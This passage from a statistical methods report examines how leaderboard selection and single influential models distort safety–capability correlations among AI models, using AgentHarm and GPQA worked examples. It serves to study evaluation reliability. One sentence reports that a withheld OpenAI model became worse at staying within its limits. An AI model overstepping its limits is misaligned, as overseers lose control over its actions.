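If the choice depends on both scores, selection can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the population. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

In a hypothetical population, capability $x$ and safety $y$ are independent standard normal variables, so their true correlation is zero. A model gets onto the leaderboard only if $x+y>1$, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. The sum $s=x+y$ has variance 2, so the share of models that get in is $1-\Phi(1/\sqrt2)$, or about 24%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

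The difference $d=x-y$ also has variance 2 and is independent of the sum. The admission rule therefore narrows the spread of $s$ and leaves the spread of $d$ alone. Since $x=(s+d)/2$ and $y=(s-d)/2$, the correlation among the listed models is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)-\operatorname{Var}(d)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)+\operatorname{Var}(d)}=\frac{v-1}{v+1},$$

where $v$ is the share of the sum's original variance that remains after selection. The standard formula for a normal distribution with its lower part cut off gives $v=0.237$, and so a correlation of −0.62 (own arithmetic). A listed model with a low capability score must have a high safety score, since it wouldn't be on the list otherwise.

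The table compares this rule with selecting models on one score. Each rule admits the top 24% of the population. The figures (own calculations) exclude random sampling error.

| True correlation | Selected on capability alone | Selected on safety alone | Selected on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.62 |
| −0.70 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.92 |

Selecting models on one score weakens the correlation but keeps its sign, while selecting on the sum of the two scores always lowers it. A true correlation of 0.62 would then fall to zero, and a benchmark that mostly measures capability would pass the *Safetywashing* test.

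It also matters whether strength on one score can compensate for weakness on the other. If developers set a separate minimum for each score, independent scores remain uncorrelated. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a minimum for safety, because the model's extra capability didn't make up for its weakness on safety. But compensation is plausible too. A company might accept a mediocre safety result from its strongest model but not from a weak one, and it might sell a weak model because that model is especially reliable.

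On a plot, this artefact looks just like a real trade-off, in which gains in capability reduce safety, because the points slope downwards in both cases. If selection on the sum of the two scores created the slope, the models missing from the plot mostly score low on both, and adding them makes the slope disappear. The slope from a real trade-off remains after they are added.

Training experiments can distinguish a real trade-off from selection without any leaderboard. If more safety training on the same model lowers its capability, the trade-off is real for that model. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* relays an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that a model has to stay within its limits without becoming lazy when it meets obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy and worse at staying within its limits.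 That fits a real trade-off, but comparing one model with its predecessor provides only weak evidence. A real trade-off and selection can also both contribute to the correlation.

### Checks that a researcher can run

The most useful first step is to look at old copies of the leaderboard. Many leaderboards keep a revision history, as Chatbot Arena did on Hugging Face, and web archives often have copies of the rest. From these, the researcher can list every model that ever appeared, with the dates it first and last appeared and its last score. Arena scores from different dates aren't directly comparable, because they depend on which other models were included at the time. To compare retired and surviving models, it's better to use scores from a date when both were active, or from a fixed set of questions that all of them answered. Old copies don't include private variants, which were never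 listed publicly.

The researcher can next compare the retired models with the surviving ones. Their capability scores give $u$ directly, and the formula then shows how much range restriction could have weakened the correlation. If some retired models also have safety scores, the researcher can fit a line to the survivors and check where the retired models fall relative to it. If they scatter evenly around the line, selection on capability alone is a reasonable assumption. If most fall below it, the survivors are safer than retired models of the same capability, and the formula doesn't apply. With five or six retired models, this check will detect only a large difference. It works better for models with downloadable weights, because outsiders can still test them after a leaderboard retires them.

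Private testing is harder to detect, but a researcher can get some idea of its effect from developers with several public variants. The researcher can compute the correlation once with each developer's best-scoring variant and once with a variant chosen by a rule that ignores scores, such as the earliest release. If the results differ a lot, selecting the best variants affects the correlation on this leaderboard. It is better still to measure capability and safety on the same API version, as Wang and colleagues did in their audit, instead of using the leaderboard's scores.

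Readers can also ask the operators how many variants each developer submitted. Yang and Chen suggest that operators ask each developer for this number and for a record of how it fixed the set of variants before seeing any benchmark results. The operators could then publish a curve showing how many hidden variants a lead could survive, depending on how similarly the variants score. They add that a declared number alone doesn't prove that the developer fixed the set beforehand.

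When models are known to be missing, the researcher can calculate bounds on the correlation. Suppose 26 listed models have a Spearman correlation of 0.40, and one more, which is more capable than all of them, has no safety score. If it is the safest of the 27, the correlation is 0.46, and if it is the least safe, 0.25. With three such models, the range is from 0.01 to 0.57 (own arithmetic). The researcher therefore can't call the correlation "low" or "high" when three models are missing from the top of the capability range, unless something else is known about them.

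There is often some evidence of where a missing model would rank. If the benchmark measures the same behaviour as OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra should rank below GPT-6 Astra on safety, which rules out the most favourable placements and lowers the upper bound on the correlation. A developer's written description can help even if the developer publishes no scores.

### When the listed models are not enough

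Correcting for range restriction requires only one more number, the standard deviation of capability scores in the full population, and those scores are often public. Selection that depends on safety is much harder to undo. For example, a leaderboard correlation of −0.62 could come from a true correlation of zero if the list includes only the top 24% of models by the sum of their capability and safety scores, from −0.21 if it includes the top half, or from −0.62 if it includes every model (own arithmetic). With thousands of models, a sharp edge in the plot might reveal the selection rule, but a few dozen are too few to show one.

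To account for models missing from a leaderboard, a researcher needs information from outside it, such as the admission rule, the number of missing models or some of their scores. Asking each listed model more questions or bootstrapping the list doesn't provide this information, because both use only the models already selected. If developers withheld an unknown number of models for safety reasons, the researcher can't calculate even bounds on the correlation, because that requires knowing how many models to add. The correlation then describes only the listed models, and the researcher can't use it to tell whether safety rises or falls with capability among the models that developers train.

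## Finding the single models that move the estimate

Removing each model in turn and recomputing the correlation shows how much that model moves the estimate. For 18 models, this takes 18 extra correlations, which a laptop can compute in well under a second. The check can't measure the effect of models that never reached the leaderboard.

### Plot first, then delete

The first step is a scatter plot with capability on the horizontal axis, safety on the vertical axis, and each point labeled with the model's name. It shows things that no summary number does, such as a lone model far from the rest, a curve, or three models from one developer in the same corner. It also makes typing errors visible, and these can produce the most influential points.

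The second step is to delete single models. After each deletion, the researcher has to redo every calculation that used the deleted model, including the other models' capability scores if these depend on the whole roster. Recalculating may make little difference, but the researcher can't know that without doing it. When Wang and colleagues rescaled their capability score on a larger set of models, one correlation for the original 21 went from −0.44 to −0.45.

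The result is a list of correlations, one per deleted model. The lowest and highest are the ends of the leave-one-out range. The full list is more useful than the range because it links each correlation to the model that was deleted.

Deleting a model shows how much it moves the estimate, but not why. A model's influence depends on its leverage and its distance from the fitted line, which Cook's distance combines into a single measure.

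### Leverage, residuals and Cook's distance

With $x_i$ for the capability score of model $i$ and $y_i$ for its safety score, as before, let $S_{xx}=\sum_k(x_k-\bar x)^2$ be the total squared spread in capability. The leverage of model $i$ is

$$h_i=\frac1n+\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}.$$

The leverage $h_i$ of model $i$ is always between $1/n$ and 1, and the average over the roster is exactly $2/n$. If the model's safety score rose by one point, the fitted line at that model's position would rise by $h_i$ points. A model with a leverage of 0.9 therefore pulls the line almost all the way to its own score.

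The residual $e_i$ is the model's safety score minus the value of the fitted line at its capability score. Looking for large residuals is a common way to find troublesome models, but it fails in the worst cases. In the six-model example from the start, the model at (95, 40) changed the correlation from 0.80 to −0.42 and has a leverage of 0.91. The line fitted to all six models passes only 4.9 points above it, and four of the other five models have larger residuals. The line fitted without it passes 55 points above it (own arithmetic). In general, the residual from the line fitted without model $i$ is $e_i/(1-h_i)$, so a model with high leverage can have a small residual even when it is far from the line fitted to the other models.

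In 1977 the statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed a measure of how much a single model moves the fitted line. For model $i$, it takes the squared difference at each model's position between the line fitted to all models and the line fitted without model $i$, sums these squares, and divides by $2s^2$. Here $s^2=\sum_k e_k^2/(n-2)$ is the variance of the scatter around the line fitted to all models, and the 2 is the number of coefficients, intercept and slope.

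This doesn't require fitting the line again. Deleting model $i$ moves the line at the position of model $j$ by $h_{ij}e_i/(1-h_i)$, where $h_{ij}=\frac1n+(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)/S_{xx}$. The squares of $h_{ij}$ over all $j$ add up to $h_i$, which gives

$$D_i=\frac{e_i^2\,h_i}{2s^2(1-h_i)^2}.$$

A model needs both leverage and a residual to get a large Cook's distance. For the model at (95, 40) it is about 15.

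Two cut-offs for $D_i$ are common, 1 and $4/n$. The first is related to Cook's comparison of $D_i$ with the F distribution with 2 and $n-2$ degrees of freedom. If $D_i$ equals the median of that distribution, deleting model $i$ moves the line's coefficients to the edge of their 50% confidence region. For 18 models the median is 0.72, so a cut-off of 1 roughly corresponds to moving the line by about as much as its own uncertainty.

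The other cut-off, $4/n$, is much stricter. It is roughly the Cook's distance of a model with average leverage and a standardised residual, $e_i/(s\sqrt{1-h_i})$, of 2. About one model in twenty has a residual that large even when nothing is wrong, so a clean roster of 18 will often have a model above $4/n$. Both cut-offs are useful for deciding which models to look at first, but neither is a formal test, and a model above either one may well belong in the roster.

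### The influence function of the correlation

Cook's distance measures how much a single AI model changes the fitted regression line, not how much it changes the safety–capability correlation. A model of average capability can have a sizeable Cook's distance simply because it raises or lowers the whole line. In their 1975 work on outliers in correlation coefficients, Devlin, Gnanadesikan and Kettenring used the influence function of $r$, which measures an observation's effect on $r$ directly.

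Let $z_x$ and $z_y$ be a model's capability and safety scores in standard deviations from the roster's means. On this scale both variances are 1 and the covariance is $r$. Now shift a small share $\varepsilon$ of the total weight onto this one model. To a first approximation, the covariance changes by $\varepsilon(z_xz_y-r)$, the variance of capability by $\varepsilon(z_x^2-1)$ and the variance of safety by $\varepsilon(z_y^2-1)$. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so it changes by $\varepsilon$ times

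$$z_xz_y-\frac{r\,(z_x^2+z_y^2)}{2}.$$

The first part is the model's own term in the correlation. The second part accounts for the wider spread that an extreme model creates, which shrinks the correlation towards zero. For a model of average capability, only $-rz_y^2/2$ is left, which is why the outlier at (45, 85) in the first example could halve the correlation but not reverse it.

A model $z$ standard deviations above both means has an influence of $z^2(1-r)$. This is positive whenever $r$ is below 1, so a model can fit the trend very well and still raise the correlation a lot.

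Deleting a model from a roster of $n$ amounts to setting $\varepsilon=-1/(n-1)$, so the correlation should change by about $-1/(n-1)$ times that model's influence. The influences of all models in the roster sum to exactly zero, so some deletions raise the correlation and others lower it. The full-roster estimate therefore normally lies inside the leave-one-out range.

### Eighteen models, deleted one at a time

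Wang and colleagues list AgentHarm safety scores and developer-reported GPQA accuracy for the 18 models that completed all three of their main benchmarks. A higher safety score means that the model completed less of a harmful task. Anyone can use these figures to calculate the correlation between the two measures, which is +0.16 (Pearson) or +0.11 (Spearman).

The table lists the models by Cook's distance. All columns after the first two scores are own arithmetic.

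| Model | GPQA (%) | AgentHarm safety | Leverage | Standardised residual | Cook's distance | Pearson without it | Spearman without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 1.93 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 33.2 | 0.24 | 0.13 | −1.46 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 33.3 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 1.46 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
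| Mistral-Nemo | 28.0 | 0.35 | 0.19 | −0.87 | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Mistral-Large | 44.0 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −1.53 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 0.31 | 0.08 | −1.15 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Nova-Lite | 42.0 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 1.06 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.7 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Nova-Pro | 46.9 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.0 | 0.39 | 0.06 | −0.86 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
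| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0 | 0.51 | 0.13 | −0.46 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3 | 0.42 | 0.06 | −0.71 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 0.47 | 0.06 | −0.51 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 49.1 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.3 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

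The Pearson correlation stays positive whichever model is removed, but it ranges from 0.04 without o3-mini to 0.33 without Llama-3.1-8B. Capability explains 0.1% of the variance in safety in the first case and 11% in the second. On the full roster, the fitted line rises by 0.023 safety points for every 10 points of GPQA. The rise per 10 points is 0.006 without o3-mini and 0.048 without Llama-3.1-8B.

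These two models are influential for different reasons. At 77.2%, o3-mini is far to the right of every other model on the plot. Its leverage of 0.30 is the highest in the roster and well above 0.22, which is twice the average and a common threshold for closer inspection. It also has one of the higher safety scores, so it raises the right end of the line.

Llama-3.1-8B is the only one of the 18 models with a Cook's distance above $4/n$, or 0.22. Checking leverage and residuals separately would miss it, because Cook's distance combines the two and neither stands out alone. Its standardised residual is the largest of the 18 but still under 2, a common limit. Gemini-2.5-Flash has slightly more leverage but barely affects the fit, because it sits almost exactly on the line. The influence of Llama-3.1-8B isn't dramatic. Its Cook's distance of 0.36 is well below 1, and means that deleting the model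 moves the line's coefficients to the edge of their 30% confidence region.

Cook's distance also ranks the models differently from their effect on the correlation. o3-mini is fourth in the table, but its deletion moves Pearson's $r$ the second most. Mistral-Large and Mistral-Nemo have nearly the same Cook's distance, but deleting Mistral-Nemo lowers the correlation by 0.09 and deleting Mistral-Large lowers it by 0.02. Mistral-Large has a capability score close to average, so it mostly lowers the fitted line without changing its slope. For reporting a correlation, the deletion columns give the result, and Cook's distance helps explain it.

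The influence function predicts the pattern of changes correctly but underestimates their size. Llama-3.1-8B lies 1.38 standard deviations below the mean in capability and 1.64 above it in safety, which gives an influence of −2.62. Dividing by 17 predicts that deleting the model will raise the correlation by 0.15, and the actual rise is 0.18. For o3-mini, the predicted fall is 0.10 and the actual fall is 0.12. One model in 18 is too large a share of the roster for a first approximation to be exact, so the correlation still has to be recomputed with each model deleted.

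The same reasoning applies to adding a model. Suppose a nineteenth model were very capable but quite unsafe, with a GPQA accuracy of 83% and an AgentHarm safety score of 0.16. With it included, the influence function predicts a correlation of −0.15, and an exact calculation gives −0.09 (own arithmetic). Adding this model would reverse the sign of the Pearson correlation, which no single deletion from this roster does.

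Deleting Llama-3.1-8B moves the estimate by 0.18. Some model is always the most influential, and in 18 random draws of two unrelated, normally distributed scores, the largest shift from a single deletion would typically be roughly 0.15 (own approximation). Llama-3.1-8B is therefore only a little more influential than the top model in a typical random sample, and the small sample size is more of a problem than this particular model.

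AgentHarm's correlation with capabilities is still low on this roster, and no single model is responsible for that. All 18 Pearson and all 18 Spearman correlations are below 40%, the level at which Ren and colleagues stop calling a correlation low.

### Ranks do not remove the problem

The usual advice for dealing with extreme scores is to switch to the Spearman correlation. This works for o3-mini, because its rank of 18 doesn't reflect how far its score is from the next model's. Its leverage drops from 0.30 to 0.20, and deleting it lowers the Spearman correlation by 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the Pearson correlation.

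Ranking limits how far a model can lie from the others, but it does not reduce the influence of Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting this model raises the Spearman correlation from 0.11 to 0.29, almost the same shift as before ranking. Its leverage even rises slightly, from 0.16 to 0.17, because the weak models have similar GPQA scores and ranking spreads them out. Llama-3.1-8B is second from the bottom in capability and first in safety. These ranks differ by 16 places out of a possible 17, and the square of that difference makes up 30% of the sum of squared rank differences (own arithmetic).

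The sign is also less stable with ranks. For this roster, the Pearson correlation stays positive after every deletion, but the Spearman correlation is zero to two decimal places without Mixtral-8x22B and −0.02 without Mistral-Nemo. A correlation this close to zero is best read as having no clear sign.

Mistral-Nemo, Mixtral-8x22B and Mistral-Large come from the same developer, and all three raise the correlation from the low end. Deleting only one leaves the other two in place, which is a reason to delete models jointly as well.

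### When the weakest model has the most leverage

The weakest model in the *Safetywashing* roster, Qwen1.5-0.5B, has the most leverage. It accounts for a quarter of the squared spread in capability, so its leverage in a straight-line fit to the 26 chat models is about $1/26+0.25$, or 0.29, compared with an average of 0.08. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, which is near the top with a score of 4.85, has a leverage of only about 0.14 (own arithmetic).

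A likely reason is that very small models score near the bottom on all 12 benchmarks, and the weighted sum adds up those shortfalls. Strong models have different strengths and hit the ceiling on easy benchmarks, so their totals are closer together. A set of models that spans a wide range of sizes will therefore often have a long tail at the weak end.

Qwen1.5-0.5B has a leverage of 0.29, so a fairly ordinary residual is enough to make it influential. For 26 models, the $4/n$ cut-off for Cook's distance is 0.15. A model with average leverage reaches it with a standardised residual of about 1.9, while Qwen1.5-0.5B reaches it with only 0.9. When the analysis uses ranks, Qwen1.5-0.5B's leverage falls to about 0.15, still nearly twice the average, and the required residual rises to 1.3 (own arithmetic).

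Leverage depends only on capability, so the same model can barely affect the correlation for one safety benchmark and decisively change it for another. Qwen1.5-0.5B therefore may not have distorted any of the published correlations. An analysis of 26 models on a dozen safety benchmarks needs a separate round of deletions for each benchmark, even though the leverages stay the same.

Weak models are also worth rechecking because a model that can barely follow instructions may get an odd safety score as a result. Its very low capability score gives it high leverage, so the odd safety score can shift the estimated correlation.

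### A narrow leave-one-out range is not precision

The leave-one-out range is too narrow to use as a margin of error. For the 18 models it runs from 0.04 to 0.33, which on its own would suggest a weak positive relationship. The ordinary 95% interval for their Pearson correlation of 0.16, from Fisher's z-transformation, runs from about −0.34 to +0.58 (own arithmetic). It is three times as wide and includes substantial correlations in both directions.

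Any two of the 18 shortened rosters share 16 models, so their correlations are bound to be similar. The confidence interval instead reflects how much the correlation could vary with a fresh draw of 18 models, none of which need be in the original roster.

There is an exact way to get from one to the other. If $r_{(i)}$ is the correlation without model $i$ and $\bar r_{(\cdot)}$ is the average of these $n$ values, the jackknife estimate of the standard error is

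$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)}-\bar r_{(\cdot)}\right)^2}.$$

This standard error equals the standard deviation of the leave-one-out values multiplied by $(n-1)/\sqrt n$. In the worked example, the standard deviation is 0.07 and the multiplier is 4.0, so the standard error is 0.28 (own arithmetic). Fisher's method implies a similar uncertainty. The leave-one-out values therefore indicate precision only after they are scaled up, and the multiplier grows with the roster, reaching 7.2 for 54 models. A large roster will nearly always have a narrow leave-one-out range, whether or not its models represent a wider population.

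*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of range side by side. The paper ranks AI agents' underlying models in two ways, by a simple average of benchmark scores and by an estimate that adjusts for test conditions. It uses Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, to measure how well each ranking agrees with outside benchmarks. The table gives the adjusted ranking's advantage.

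| Outside benchmark | Models | Advantage | Leave-one-out range | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20 | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.26 | −0.05 to 0.50 |
| BFCL | 7 | 0.29 | 0.00 to 0.53 | −0.56 to 1.11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.82 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.53 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.00 to 1.23 |

Removing any single model does not reverse the advantage on any of the four, but all the bootstrap intervals include zero. The leave-one-out ranges are between a quarter and a third as wide as those intervals. Hardy and colleagues rightly call the ranges "influence diagnostics, not confidence intervals". They also warn that intervals from six or seven models are only exploratory, so the bootstrap intervals shouldn't be taken too literally either.

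### Fourteen deletions with the same sign

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026, a different Wang from the audit's) has the most complete published list of deletions for a question close to this one. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and had other language models grade the severity of each answer's errors from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication). For each model he fitted a number $b$, which is lower when a larger share of the model's serious errors are very serious. He then correlated $b$ with model size across the 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Size is only a stand-in for capability, but the statistics are the same.

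The Spearman correlation is negative, so larger models had a worse mix of errors. It stays negative when any one of the 14 models is removed, ranging from −0.61 without Seed-OSS-36B to −0.78 without Ministral-14B, and the p-value never rises above 0.03. Seed-OSS-36B is the largest model and has the heaviest tail of severe errors, so it strengthens the correlation by fitting the trend at its far end.

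However, the table gives the correlation on all 14 models as −0.56, which lies outside the range of its own leave-one-out correlations. That should hardly ever happen, because the influences of a roster's models cancel out. The table probably mixes two versions of the data. An earlier run with 4,000 questions had a correlation of −0.69, which fits the leave-one-out results, and the values of $b$ in another appendix give about −0.68. The p-value of 0.006 beside −0.56 also fits the earlier figure, since a correlation of −0.56 with 14 models would have a p-value of about 0.04 (own arithmetic). The 14 leave-one-out correlations are therefore probably correct for the smaller, 4,000-question set. Checking that the full estimate lies inside the leave-one-out range takes a second and can catch this kind of error.

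The result also depends heavily on the severity cut-off above which errors count when fitting $b$, and deleting models doesn't test that choice. Wang let a procedure choose the cut-off separately for each model, and the correlation was negative in all 14 deletions. With a fixed cut-off of 1.5 for all models, the correlation is +0.84, and with a rule requiring at least 100 errors above the cut-off, it is +0.79. Wang interprets this as two real effects, with larger models making fewer small slips but having a worse mix of serious errors. He may be right, but the 14 negative results make the finding look more solid than it is, because another reasonable way of choosing the cut-off gives an equally strong correlation with the opposite sign.

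Wang also deleted the graders one at a time. The correlation remained negative in all 22 cases but was statistically significant in only 6, so the estimate was more sensitive to the choice of graders than to the choice of models being graded.

### Fifty-four models and a different quantity

In the same paper as the comparison above, Hardy and colleagues ran a much larger test of the effect of removing single models, using 54 models, nine agent benchmarks and 29,923 attempts at tasks. They split the variation in success into shares for tasks, benchmarks, models, the software around the model, and combinations of these, then repeated the analysis 54 times, leaving out a different model each time. The share for tasks stayed between 32.0% and 33.4%, and the share for models stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%, averaging 3.3%. They conclude that no single model strongly influences the main results.

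This is reassuring about their analysis, but it is weak evidence that safety–capability correlations are robust to removing a single model. Their analysis includes three times as many models as the worked example, so each has less influence. It also measures shares of variance rather than correlations, and most of the variance came from tasks and benchmarks, which stay in the data when a model is removed. The model share, which is the part most like a safety–capability question, is less stable than it looks, since it fell from 3.3% to 2.8%, a relative drop of about 15%.

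Their other deletions moved the results more. When they removed one combination of benchmark and surrounding software at a time, the model share ranged from 2.6% to 4.4%. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark that separated the models best, lowered the estimated reliability of the rankings more than removing any other. The equivalent test for a safety–capability correlation would be to drop one of the ability benchmarks behind the capability score, which is as easy as dropping a model.

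### Counting signs

Some papers check only whether each correlation keeps its sign. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Table, Many Queries* for 133 rank correlations between skills of models that work with tables. They removed each method in turn and marked every correlation that changed sign or became zero at least once. 89 kept their sign throughout (own count). In the worst group, which compared generating synthetic data with predicting numerical values, only 9 of 21 did.

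A third of the correlations failed the sign test, which is a useful warning from a neighbouring field, where the samples contain many datasets as well as many methods. But the test discards too much information to summarise a single correlation. In the worked example, the Pearson correlation passes even though it nearly vanishes when o3-mini is removed, while the Spearman correlation on the same data fails because of a change from 0.11 to −0.02, which hardly matters. A correlation that fell from 0.80 to 0.05 after one deletion would also pass. Reporting the lowest and highest values, with the names of the two models whose removal produces them, takes no more space than a count of signs.

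## Deleting pairs, families and developers together

When several models shift a correlation in the same direction, as Mistral's three do, deleting them one at a time can understate the group's influence. The researcher therefore also has to delete them together.

### How two models hide each other

Statisticians call this problem masking. The five models from the first example have a correlation of 0.80. Adding two very capable models, both at (95, 40), lowers it to −0.59. Deleting one of the added models gives −0.42, and deleting any one of the original five gives a value between −0.74 and −0.57. The correlation therefore stays negative whichever single model is deleted, but deleting both added models returns it to 0.80 (own arithmetic).

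Cook's distance also fails to flag the twins. It was about 15 when there was only one model at (95, 40), but with two it is 0.08 for each, far below the $4/n$ cut-off of 0.57. Each twin keeps the fitted line close to the other, so both have small residuals and deleting either one barely moves the line.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for deleting any set of observations from a regression. For a straight line with slope $b$, deleting a set $S$ of models gives a new slope $b_{(S)}$, where

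$$b-b_{(S)}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}(x_i-\bar x_{(S)})\,e_i}{S_{xx(S)}}.$$

The residuals $e_i$ come from the line fitted to all models, while the mean $\bar x_{(S)}$ and the squared spread $S_{xx(S)}$ are computed from the remaining models. Deleting one twin gives −107/2333, which changes the slope by only 0.05. Deleting both gives −257/250, which changes it by 1.03. The numerator grows by a factor of 2.4, but the denominator shrinks by a factor of 9 because the twins accounted for nearly all of the spread in capability.

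Adding up the effects of single deletions therefore doesn't give the effect of a joint deletion. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, prove that as two neighbouring points move further from the rest, the sum of their single effects shrinks to zero, while the effect of deleting both generally does not. They also simulated 1,000 points with a falling trend and ten distant points that made the overall slope positive (0.52). Removing the ten changed the slope to −0.99, but methods that add up single effects picked a mixture of ordinary and distant points to remove and never found the reversal.

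A simple greedy search did find it. This search deletes the most influential point, recomputes everything, and repeats. Huang and colleagues could make the search fail only with data they had built for that purpose.

### All 153 pairs

With a few dozen models, an analyst can delete every pair in turn. A roster of $n$ models has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 153 for 18 models and 780 for 40. The procedure is the same as for single deletions, including recalculating any capability score that depends on the roster.

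For the 18 models with both AgentHarm and GPQA scores, the Pearson correlation is +0.16. Deleting any one model gives a correlation between +0.04 and +0.33, and deleting any two gives one between −0.09 and +0.51. The pair-deletion range and the results for the deletions below are this report's own calculations.

The top of that range comes from deleting Llama-3.1-8B and Claude-3-Haiku, which are both weak and both score high on safety. Deleting each one alone raises the correlation by 0.18 and 0.11 respectively, a total of 0.29, but deleting both raises it by 0.35. Once Llama-3.1-8B is gone, deleting Claude-3-Haiku raises the correlation by 0.17 instead of 0.11, so there is some masking, though much less than with the twins. Using ranks doesn't reduce the effect of deleting both, since the Spearman correlation also rises by 0.35, from 0.11 to 0.46.

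Deleting o3-mini and Mixtral-8x22B gives the lowest correlation, −0.09. The correlation is negative after deleting any of six of the 153 pairs, but it falls below −0.02 for only three. Deleting either of two pairs raises it above the 40% threshold for a low correlation, one of them only just, whereas it stayed low when any one model was deleted.

After Llama-3.1-8B and Claude-3-Haiku are removed, an ordinary significance test on the remaining 16 models gives a p-value just under 0.05. That p-value is invalid because the test requires that nobody chose the models by looking at their scores.

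### The smallest set that overturns a result

A researcher can look for the smallest number of models whose removal reverses a conclusion, instead of fixing the number of deletions. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) provides a fast way to do this for large samples. In one of its examples, a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on business profit was slightly negative. Removing one household made the estimate slightly positive, and removing 15 made it positive and statistically significant.

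Trying every set of 15 households is impossible, so Broderick and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Give every observation a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the estimate changes as one weight changes. This is the observation's influence score. For a correlation, it is the influence function from the previous section divided by $n$.
2. Sort the observations by influence score.
3. Starting with those that support the conclusion most, add up the scores until the predicted total change is large enough to reverse it.
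4. Delete those observations and run the analysis again.

The last step matters most because an actual reversal proves that a set of this size can overturn the conclusion, however rough the approximation was. If the conclusion doesn't reverse, a different set of the same size might still overturn it.

In the 18-model example, o3-mini and Mixtral-8x22B have the largest positive influence scores, 0.097 and 0.088. Their sum is larger than the correlation of 0.156, so the approximation correctly predicts that deleting both models makes the correlation negative. The predicted value is −0.03 and the exact value is −0.09.

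The approximation does worse in the other direction. For Llama-3.1-8B and Claude-3-Haiku, it predicts a rise to 0.395, just short of the 40% threshold, but the exact result is 0.51. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, as the previous section did for single deletions, gives 0.41, so the prediction is too rough to show whether the pair crosses the threshold. Broderick and colleagues found the approximation very good in a simulated regression when they removed less than about 2.5% of the data, but one model out of 18 is already 5.6%. With so few models, it is better to compute the exact result for all 153 pairs, then for all 816 triples if no pair overturns the result.

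The approximation is still useful for the data behind a model's score, such as thousands of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two human votes from Chatbot Arena data swaps the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. This is worrying for anyone who cares which model ranks first, but a swap between neighbours hardly affects a safety–capability correlation.

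Broderick and colleagues also explain that a result is fragile when the change needed to overturn it is small relative to the noise. For a correlation, the noise is the root mean square of the models' influences. In the 18-model example, the noise is about 1.0, and a change of only 0.16 reverses the sign. A result can be this fragile even when all the data are correct. Adding models wouldn't necessarily help if the number of deletions grows with the number of models. With 180 models and a correlation of 0.16, deleting the 20 models that raise the correlation most would probably still reverse the sign, even though the confidence interval would be much narrower.

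### A baseline for the worst deletion

Eighteen models form 153 pairs, and deleting the most influential pair will weaken almost any estimate. Finding a pair whose deletion reverses the sign of a weak correlation therefore proves little. The search is still useful because a researcher can work out how much the estimate should change with an ordinary roster of models and compare the observed change with that.

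The way to do this is to simulate rosters with the same number of models and the same correlation:

1. Keep the 18 capability scores and standardise them to $z_i$, with mean 0 and variance 1. This keeps each model's leverage as it is.
2. Draw 18 random normal numbers, remove any linear relationship with $z$, and standardise what is left to $u_i$.
3. Set the simulated safety scores to $rz_i+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,u_i$, which makes the correlation exactly $r$.
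4. Delete every pair in turn and record the highest and lowest correlations.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and see how often the simulated extremes go beyond the real ones.

The real pair is unusual if only 1% of the simulated rosters have a pair as influential, but if 30% do, the small sample is enough to explain its influence. For rank correlations, the simulation should also convert the scores to ranks before deleting anything.

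A rough answer doesn't require simulation. When both scores are normally distributed, a random model's influence on the correlation has the same distribution as $(1-r^2)$ times the product of two independent standard normal variables. By this approximation, well over half of rosters with 18 models and a correlation of 0.16 contain a pair whose deletion reverses the sign. Between a tenth and a quarter contain a pair that raises the correlation as much as Llama-3.1-8B and Claude-3-Haiku do (own approximation). Neither result from the pair search is therefore a reason to suspect those particular models.

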